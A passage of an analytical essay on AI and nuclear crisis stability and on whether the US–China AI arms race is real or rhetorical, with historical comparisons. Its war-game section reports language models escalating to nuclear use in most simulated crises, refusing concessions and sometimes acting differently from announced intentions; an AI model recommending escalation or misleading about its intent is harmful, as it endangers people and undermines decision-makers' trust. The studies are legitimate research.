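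He makes the case with two invented conflicts over Taiwan. One is a more detailed version of the "2030 Flash War". An American advisory system interprets movements of Chinese missile launchers as a serious threat and recommends a show of force. China's system interprets the resulting American communications as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. The American system recommends a limited nuclear response 85 minutes after the collision at sea. Neither country uses fully autonomous weapons, and leaders approve the crucial steps, so a promise to keep people in control would not have prevented this war.

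In the other conflict, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders disable an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a naval base that houses China's nuclear submarines. China sees this as an attack on its deterrent and eventually sets off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning.

Johnson concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model. That conclusion is too strong, because he decided how both stories would end. They can show that a path to nuclear war is conceivable but not that it is likely. He acknowledges that better evidence is lacking. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, no two nuclear powers have fought a war with AI, and researchers have drawn most of their conclusions about the paradox from two rivalries, between the US and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan.

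A more persuasive argument in the article comes from Robert Jervis, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves first. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to produce the same fear. AI that improved warning and control might have a similar effect. To use invented numbers, if each crisis carried a 1% risk of nuclear use, the total risk over 20 crises would be 18%. If AI cut the risk per crisis to 0.5%, but leaders felt safer and got into 60 crises, the total would rise to 26%. Making each crisis safer therefore isn't enough if leaders respond by taking more risks.

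### War games with language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Their studies bear mainly on Johnson's worry about machine advice and have little to do with missile hunting or swarms.

Payne, of King's College London, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

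The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulated accidents raised its choice to the maximum. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game.

The game's rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. In some scenarios, the model was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Escalating was therefore a good way to win the game, whereas a real leader who used nuclear weapons would not simply gain territory. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

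Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, used a simpler and much larger test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country that each model was advising. Eight models answered every question five times by choosing from a list, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actually using them in under 2% of its answers.

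Payne's 95% is much higher partly because Payne counted games, whereas Jensen's team counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each of 30 decisions carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the scoring rules, the choice of models or the way each move in a game provokes the next.

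The benchmark gives more reason to worry about consistency. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A commander who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. The models also recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

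Small changes in instructions can make models more or less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which copies of one small model played eight countries. The model's average escalation score fell by 57% when they asked it to think about de-escalation before it acted, and by 48% when they reduced the randomness of its answers almost to zero. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have had a very low escalation score.

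The same sensitivity is also a danger, because an officer whose question conveys fear in a real crisis may get more aggressive advice than the designers saw in testing. Jensen and colleagues found that mentioning a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points. According to their summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

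None of these three studies compared the models with people. An earlier study, which both Payne and Jensen's team cite, found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–Chinese crisis. Nobody has shown how real leaders, whose decisions determine whether deterrence holds, would use advice from these models.

### Crisis instability and arms race instability

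The mechanisms above mostly threaten crisis stability, because they pressure rivals to use the weapons they already have. A separate problem, arms race instability, is pressure to acquire more or better weapons. Geist and Lohn also distinguish a crisis from a surprise attack, because measures that prevent one can make the other worse. Automatic retaliation is good protection against a surprise attack, but it could be disastrous if there were a false alarm during a crisis.

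AI could cause crisis instability without any arms race, as in the "2030 Flash War". The two countries in that story might have bought their advisory systems years earlier to save on staff. Proof that officers trust faulty machine advice would be strong evidence of danger in a crisis, but it would not show that either country was arming because of the other.

An arms race can also make crises safer. Suppose the country with 100 launchers faces a rival that has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The rival then has a 37% chance of destroying them all in a first strike. That chance falls to 13% if the country has 200 launchers, and to about 10% if it has 230. The rival may see the new launchers as a threat and build more weapons too, which would be an arms race by most definitions. But the country now has less reason to fire early in a crisis. If the rival had a 99.9% chance of destroying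 each launcher, the country would need about 2,300 to keep the chance of losing them all at 10%, so it would probably look for better hiding places or more submarines instead.

Of Johnson's mechanisms, missile hunting is the most clearly connected to an arms race, because a state that fears for its missiles has a reason to build more of them. This could happen even if the technology did not work. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as an earlier case in which states pursued a system that was not viable and still upset the arms balance. Delegation and bad advice have a much weaker connection to an arms race, since more missiles would not solve either problem.

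Language models can also be more prone to one kind of instability than the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful of the eight models in the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues wrote, and it never recommended using nuclear weapons. But when asked whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, it refused more often than five of the other seven models. In a small follow-up test that let models propose their own answers on arms control, 14 of 24 responses rejected the listed options and suggested cooperating under certain conditions, so the forced choice may have made the models look more hostile to agreements than they were. Even so, Claude's results in the escalation scenarios were a poor guide to how it would compare with the other models on arms control.

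## The argument that the arms race is socially constructed

In Johnson's account of deterrence, a state may build more missiles because it believes its launchers are exposed, even if its rival could not find any of them. Some critics think the arms race as a whole works this way. They see it as a social construction, something that exists because of what people say, believe and do about it. Money is the standard example, since a banknote buys things only because people expect others to accept it.

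Critics who take this view often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The label is false | Rivals building up military AI unusually fast, each because of the other |
| The label serves those who use it | Companies and officials using it as readily when it hurts them as when it helps |
| The label brings about what it describes | A build-up that began before the talk, or would have gone just as fast without it |

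The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), introducing an article by Heather Roff, called the arms race frame "fundamentally inaccurate" and potentially dangerous. Scharre made both claims in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of all-powerful machines fuels competition between nations and helps technology firms by weakening the case for regulation. But it also stated that "an actual arms race" in AI-powered military technology was already under way.

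Nature's position is consistent, because the label "arms race" can be both profitable and true. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from reports of burglaries whether or not the reports are true. It is harder to maintain for long that the label is both false and self-fulfilling. If it was wrong in 2019 and repeating it helps to start a race, it could be right by 2026. A critic who makes both claims therefore has to say when each applied.

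### Securitization and shared beliefs

Barry Buzan, whose scale of arms racing came up earlier, helped develop the theory of securitization with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in the 1990s. They argued that a matter becomes a security threat when someone successfully presents it as one. A speaker declares that something valuable, such as a nation or its way of life, may not survive, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. The matter is securitized only if the audience accepts this.

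American debate about Chinese AI contains clear attempts to present it as a threat. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement, along with an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Much of the audience seems to agree. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

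Securitization theory explains how people come to accept something as a threat, and it deliberately leaves aside whether the threat is real. Showing that Washington has securitized Chinese AI therefore does not show that the arms race label is false.

Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, made a broader argument in the same decade. He pointed out that five North Korean nuclear weapons would worry the United States more than 500 British ones, even though the British weapons could do far more damage. The difference comes from what the governments believe about each other. Wendt thought a security dilemma consisted largely of such beliefs, with two states distrusting each other so much that each assumes the worst. They learned this distrust from their earlier dealings, so they might also unlearn it.

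Under this theory, a constructed rivalry is still real. If only one government stops believing in the rivalry, it still faces the other's weapons, just as a single shopper who stops believing in money still has to pay. Writers who conclude that a constructed rivalry is fictional are making a stronger claim than Wendt did.

### Whether China is racing

Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, objected that AI is many technologies, used to classify, optimise and predict, and that most of their uses are probably not military. Scharre, in an essay posted by CNAS (2021), quotes her view that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Her point counts against calling all competition in AI an arms race, but leaves open whether there is an arms race in military AI.

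Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), also at Cambridge, had been more cautious. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* assessed the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They thought these risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead.

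Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further in an essay called "The most dangerous fiction". It examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to dominate the world. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him with approval and add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, found that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race to AGI but that no such race had begun.

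The evidence about China comes mostly from its published plans and visible investments. Transformer's article, which draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

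These documents are only moderately good evidence, because a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to describe it in an economic plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer counters that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a shortage of money and chips is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do with more of both. Better evidence against a state-led push for AGI is that Beijing has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control. Such a push would probably require this, and it would be hard to hide.

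*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage objecting that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

The objection is much weaker for military AI. Chinese officers and engineers have written for a decade about catching up with American military AI, and China's armed forces have issued thousands of requests for related products. This shows that there are two competitors, but not that either is building up unusually fast. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), is similarly mixed. Its title includes the phrase "The Race That Isn't One", but its introduction describes states and firms using a wide range of policies to keep their advantage over competitors.

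Critics therefore have a good case that the governments are not yet racing each other to superintelligence. Their case about military AI is weaker, and much of their evidence was not meant to address it.

### Who gains from race talk

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, has documented how companies use the idea of a race. Its timeline, *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, begins with a November 2017 speech by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. His prediction for 2025 was wrong for the most capable models.

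AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued that companies and security officials increasingly used the race to resist regulation of large American technology firms. It found this argument in debates about competition law, data privacy and government support for AI. Two years later, the institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reported that companies, which had first used the race mainly to avoid regulation, now also used it to ask for investment, subsidies and favourable export policies.

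Transformer gives several examples:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.
- A website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned Californians in 2024 that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI".
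- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

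The last example is the most useful, because someone who heard the claim and could look into it decided that it was a way of asking for money. The other examples show that the speaker stood to gain, which doesn't prove that the speaker was insincere. Some of these people probably believe what they say.

Better evidence comes from disputes in which companies have opposite interests. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on selling chips to China, arguing that China could otherwise overtake the United States. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. AI Now points out that the arms race has become a "double-edged sword" for Nvidia and Oracle because they lose customers under export controls. Nvidia responded by redefining what it would mean to win rather than denying that there was a race. We would expect this if companies described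 the race to suit their business, though people at chip companies may sincerely come to think that selling chips is patriotic.

The effect of the talk is less clear. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign, and the governor then vetoed it. AI Now lists the race among the key arguments against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills, but companies also had many other arguments and a lot of lobbying money.

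The critics have interests too. AI Now campaigns for tighter regulation, so it has a reason to find the industry's main excuse unconvincing. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the organisations that the article says shaped President Biden's China policy. The article discloses this funding and still criticises those policies.

Research on racial imagery in the press suggests why American audiences might so readily accept the idea of an AI arms race. Some coverage presents the race as a contest between civilisations, an idea made famous in 1993 by Samuel Huntington, who had also defined arms races in 1958. Other coverage portrays Chinese competitors as devious and brutal, in ways that recall American fears of Japanese carmakers in the 1980s. Such fears have hurt people who had nothing to do with the competition. In 1982 two men in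 Detroit killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, in an attack that became a symbol of anti-Japanese anger. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative looked for spies in American research institutions, and critics accused it of racial profiling. The research on imagery relies on close reading of chosen articles, so it can show that the imagery exists but not how common it is. A military build-up can also be real even if prejudiced coverage exaggerates it.

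### Four descriptions of DeepSeek

The most detailed recent study of race talk concerns R1, a language model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how people in the US and China described R1 over the following months. They took official views from US government texts and Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, and public discussion from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They then compared how each group interpreted the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek had trained the model.

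| Group | Dominant description of the chip |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | China still bound to CUDA, Nvidia's software |

The chip was the H800, a less powerful version that Nvidia made to sell legally in China. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet argued that the controls were an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could work. Engineers on Zhihu cheered the model but noted that it still depended on American software. Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's shares, which lost nearly $600 billion on 27 January 2025 because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

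Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race reinforce themselves. Officials use the claims to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They call this "discursive-material articulation", meaning that talk and physical things shape each other. Their clearest case is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made because of export controls. A Chinese company did well with it, and American officials took this as a reason for more controls.

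Data centres are another example. Before R1, the belief that better AI requires ever more computing power had already shaped investment and electricity planning. It led companies to build data centres, which then looked like evidence that the belief was right. Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up this belief even though R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed, and US officials called for faster construction.

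The cycle is a useful idea because, unlike action and reaction, it can run inside one country without a rival responding. Officials caught in it can treat their own earlier spending as proof that a race is on. Two separate domestic cycles could therefore increase AI spending on both sides, much like the independent arms industries in Smith's warning about Richardson's equations.

But the study provides weaker support for its main conclusion, that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". The two official descriptions, a threat in Washington and a triumph in Beijing, are what one would expect from governments in a real race. Americans and Soviets also described the Sputnik satellite in opposite ways in 1957, and they then raced to the moon. The online discussions also do not show that technology enthusiasts see the race as a construct, as Liu and Widder suggest they do. An engineer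 who worries about dependence on CUDA may believe in the race and think China is losing it.

The official texts are not quite comparable either, since a congressional committee writes to influence policy and Xinhuanet writes for the general public. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. The cycle does not explain this loosening, which suggests that the country has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. R1 is also a commercial product, so the study is better evidence about technological rivalry than about weapons.

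### How talk could create a race

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a financially sound bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, so depositors withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail and the rumour come true.

The stag hunt described earlier shows how the same thing could happen between two armed states. With the payoffs used there, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose a government puts that chance at 70%. Restraint is worth 2.8 on average and arming 2.7, so the government holds back. If a year of speeches about a race lowers its estimate to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so it arms. Its rival sees this, lowers its own estimate and arms as well.

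The speeches matter in this example only because the government was already close to the threshold. If they had lowered its estimate from 95% to 85%, the government would still not have armed. The speeches would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, since both states arm regardless of what they expect of each other. Anyone who thinks race talk is dangerous therefore assumes that the countries have something like stag-hunt preferences.

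For talk to cause a real arms race, it would have to change what one country does with its armed forces, and the other country would have to respond. There is reasonable evidence that talk has changed what the United States does. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Schmidt warned about China's progress and called for the Pentagon's AI spending to rise fivefold. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That increase is much smaller than the commission wanted, and the request might have grown anyway as the technology improved.

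Companies also changed their rules on military work. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security in November, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. AI Now connects these decisions to the government increasingly treating AI as a security matter. Google's decision is the most striking because in 2018 the company had decided to stop working on Project Maven after its employees protested. But defence contracts are valuable, and a company might have wanted them without any talk of China. The language of a race has since appeared in military orders too, including a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum on adopting AI faster.

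Talk of a race could also make AI systems less safe. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that companies use the race to avoid safety and security scrutiny of military AI while promising the government technologies whose benefits they have not demonstrated.

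There is less evidence that China responds to this rhetoric. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One person's remark is weak evidence, but it describes the mechanism the argument proposes, in which American rhetoric weakens the position of the Chinese people most likely to favour restraint.

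Most of the other evidence concerns actions rather than talk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to harsher measures. China would presumably have objected to losing access to advanced chips even if no American had used the word "race". Talk of a race may still have been an indirect cause if it helped to produce the controls. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race in the future if the narrative takes hold.

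### How much of this Johnson accepts

Johnson's 2022 chapter contains much of this argument. Besides the warning about framing, for which he cites Roff, he describes Washington's tone as "alarmist" and contrasts "public narratives" about the balance of power with "what is happening". He also writes that the mere perception of a threat to America's first-mover advantage could have severe consequences for the region.

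But Johnson relies for his account of perception on Robert Jervis, whose 1976 book on the subject was about leaders who misread their rivals' real intentions. Wendt thought that states partly create each other's intentions by how they treat each other. Johnson is closer to Jervis. He allows that American fears may be inaccurate, but he doesn't suggest that the rivalry itself consists of beliefs, and he ends the chapter by citing Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the opposing school.

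Johnson also has trouble separating perceptions from facts. Just after describing Washington's perception of China's aims as "accurate or otherwise", he says Chinese networks could dominate the communications of every country that joins China's Belt and Road investment programme, and compares this to the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, imperial Japan's name for its wartime empire. It is unclear whether he is reporting an American fear or agreeing with it. Similarly, he uses the phrase "Sputnik moment" both for the effect of AlphaGo's victory on China and for the effect of new technology on Washington. Both are examples of the language he advises against.

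Johnson pays little attention to who benefits. When he cites John Allen and Amir Husain's call for the United States to move faster, he identifies Husain as the head of an AI company but does not mention that such a company might gain from the policy. He could use AI Now's work to fill this gap without changing his view that the military competition is dangerous.

### The realist reply

Realists explain what states do mainly by their relative power and the lack of any higher authority to protect them. They can accept that rivalries are socially constructed and still say that this changes little. A drone built in response to an exaggerated threat is as deadly as any other, and neighboring countries have to prepare for it. Britain's four extra Dreadnoughts of 1909, for example, added real strength to its navy even though they were built because of a mistaken fear.

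They would also deny that talk causes the uncertainty. No government can be sure what another intends, and a peaceful government may be replaced by an aggressive one. AI adds to the uncertainty because it is hard to count and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the available tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. If every American official stopped using the word "race" tomorrow, Chinese officers would still have to guess how well American targeting software works.

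Wendt's British example answers part of this well. The United States cannot be certain of Britain's future intentions or inspect all of its military software, yet it isn't arming against Britain. Uncertainty leads to a build-up only when a state already has reasons for suspicion, and talk of an arms race can create some of those reasons.

The United States and China, though, have other reasons for their rivalry. China claims Taiwan, the United States sells Taiwan weapons, and each military has planned for a war over the island since long before anyone spoke of an AI race. A territorial dispute is also a social fact in Wendt's sense, but technology companies did not create this one and could not end it by changing their language.

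This reply does not weaken the claim that race talk serves those who use it, because that claim does not depend on whether the rivalry is real. But of the three claims, it is also the least relevant to whether there is an arms race. The claim that the label is false is convincing for a race between governments to superintelligence. For military AI, it depends on what the armed forces are buying and why, which cannot be settled by studying speeches. The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claim that talk brings about an arms race. Talk has probably made the United States move faster and take fewer precautions, but there is little evidence that it has changed what China's military does.

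The reply also implies a limit to what changing the language could achieve. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that describing AI development differently might encourage cooperation. In a stag hunt it could, if it made each side more confident that the other would hold back. But a government that stopped using the word "race" but kept buying the same weapons would give its rival little reason for that confidence.

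## Which observations would tell an arms race from rhetoric

What governments buy is better evidence of an arms race than what their officials say, but purchases need interpreting too. Two countries can both spend heavily on military AI for reasons that have little to do with each other. Four explanations are worth telling apart:

- Action and reaction: each side builds up because of what the other has built or seems about to build. This is an arms race in the usual sense.
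- Ordinary modernisation: armed forces adopt AI because it has become useful and easy to buy, and they compete mainly over who uses it best. Scharre's "adoption competition" is a version of this.
- Domestic interests: companies, armed services and politicians push for the spending because they gain from it, and the rival is mostly a justification.
- Talk that became real: at first neither side was building up because of the other, but claims about a race persuaded one of them to start, and the other responded.

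Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| What to look at | Action and reaction | Ordinary modernisation | Domestic interests | Talk that became real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | Unusually fast on both sides | Steady, in line with what the technology can do | Tied to elections and lobbying, and possibly fast on one side only | Slow, then fast on both sides |
| Timing | One side's moves follow particular moves by the other | Both sides move when new products appear | No regular link to the rival | Early moves follow speeches, later ones follow the rival |
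| Systems bought | Copies of the rival's weapons, or defences against them | A broad mix, including logistics and office software | Whatever domestic suppliers sell | Showpieces first, then copies and defences |
| Testing standards | Looser when the rival seems ahead | Stable, or stricter with experience | Looser where tests delay contracts | Looser after alarming claims about the rival |
| Secrecy | High, apart from displays meant to deter | Low for everyday uses | Threats and successes publicised, failures hidden | Loud claims with few details, then real secrecy |
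| Estimate of the threat revised down | Build-up slows after a delay | Little change | Little change, with new reasons given | Build-up slows only if the rival has not yet responded |

The explanations can all be partly true. A government might decide to buy drones because its rival has them, then choose a particular drone because the factory is in an influential senator's state. Once talk has led both sides to build, the result looks like any other arms race. Only the early history can show whether the speeches came before or after the rival's build-up.

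### Why the usual evidence settles so little

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Big AI budgets, new military AI offices and warnings about falling behind are likely under all four explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities for two of the explanations, an arms race and domestic interests. The fourth column is the probability of the observation under an arms race divided by its probability under domestic interests. The observation multiplies the odds of an arms race by this ratio. The last column shows the result for someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely.

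| Observation | Probability in an arms race | Probability under domestic interests | Odds multiplied by | Belief in an arms race goes from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget surges | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| The budget does not surge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| One side shows restraint and the other then makes a cut | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| One side shows restraint and the other makes no cut | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |

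A surge in spending barely raises the odds that there is an arms race, because lobbying could easily have produced it too. A cut that follows a rival's restraint raises them a lot, because companies and officials who profit from a programme have no reason to shrink it when a foreign country shrinks its own. It would take six independent surges to outweigh one such cut, and successive budgets are not independent, since they mostly pay for the same programmes. The absence of a surge is also more informative than a surge, which supports Scharre's decision to start with the budget.

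The trouble is that rivals rarely show restraint, so the most informative observation is seldom available. The alternatives all have weaknesses.

Timing can mislead when both sides react to the same event. For example, Chinese military interest in AI rose after both the US Third Offset Strategy and AlphaGo's victory, but AlphaGo's victory might have caught any military's attention. The most useful cases are therefore those in which one country made a move that only its rival had a reason to respond to.

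The systems that countries buy can help show whether they are in an arms race when one side's weapon has an obvious counterpart on the other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* mentions that Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Much military AI has no such counterpart. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War: The Rise of a Military Tech Complex* says King's main argument is that armed forces use AI primarily to support human judgement, not to replace it. Even a country with no enemies would have reason to buy software that helps staff officers read reports faster.

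Armed forces cut corners on testing even without an arms race, so falling testing standards are not clear evidence of one. Besides the V-22 Osprey, Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called this "acquisition malpractice". Yet the F-35 took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, so haste at one stage does not show that a whole programme is being rushed.

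Accidents are weak evidence for a similar reason. Between 2006 and 2020 more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the armed forces, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. A researcher would need to see safety standards change after news about a rival. American standards for AI were already low, since a RAND study in 2019 found the Pentagon's testing processes "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and worked well. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a new framework for testing AI, so policy at that point was moving in the opposite direction from what we would expect in an arms race.

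Internal records are the best evidence because they can show why officials made a decision. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so the method is easiest to try out on older cases.

### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1914

The Anglo-German naval race is the standard example of an arms race, although Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, considers calling it the prototype misleading. He writes that the race both resulted from the antagonism between the two countries and helped shape it.

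The table below adds up the dreadnought battleships that History Learning Site, a website for students, lists for each year. It leaves out the faster but more lightly armoured battle-cruisers, which the website counts separately.

| Running total to | British battleships | German battleships | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
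| 1910 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 1911 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 1912 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 1913 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Britain's lead shrank from four ships in 1907 to one in 1909, then grew to twelve by 1914. Britain may have been reacting to its shrinking lead, with a delay because battleships take time to approve and build. But a replacement programme that happened to peak in the later years would produce the same pattern.

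The record of decisions is much more informative. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the British parliament approved only two capital ships (battleships and battle-cruisers) for 1908–09. After Germany sped up its building, parliament approved eight for 1909–10 and was prepared to cancel four if Germany agreed to negotiate an end to the race. Shipyards looking for work would not have made their orders depend on German diplomacy. This offer resembles the most informative observation in the invented example, except that Germany did not accept it and Britain had laid down all eight ships by May 1910.

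Both governments also set their aims relative to the other's fleet. In April 1909 Britain was willing to settle for 60% more capital ships than Germany had. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, would accept only four British ships for every three German ones, or 33% more. If those ratios had applied to battleships alone, Germany's 17 would have limited Britain to 27 under the British proposal and 23 under the German one, both fewer than Britain's 29.

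Britain also reacted to Germany by moving battleships it already owned, which a shipbuilding budget would not show. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* records that Britain had 16 battleships in home waters at the start of 1904 and 25 by the end of 1905. Improved relations with France allowed it to move ships to face Germany. A military that reassigns its existing drones or software engineers to a new opponent could react just as strongly without spending more.

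The German side fits an arms race less neatly. Bönker writes that the navy bills of 1898 and 1900 planned a massive expansion aimed against Britain, but also that Germany wanted to become a viable world power. The 1898 law planned nineteen battleships and the 1900 law raised the number to thirty-eight, with construction spread over many years. Germany set this timetable so far ahead that it cannot have been responding to each new British ship. Tirpitz also hoped that the fleet would help with political problems at home. Even in this case, then, an analyst would have found clear reactions on one side and mixed motives on the other.

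### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The following month, the Gaither committee, a panel set up to advise President Eisenhower, delivered an alarming report on the Soviet threat. John F. Kennedy then made the gap a theme of his election campaigns.

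In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The actual number of operational missiles was about four.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the administration expanded the missile programmes it had inherited. It approved several hundred more Minuteman missiles after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans in silos, along with 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines.

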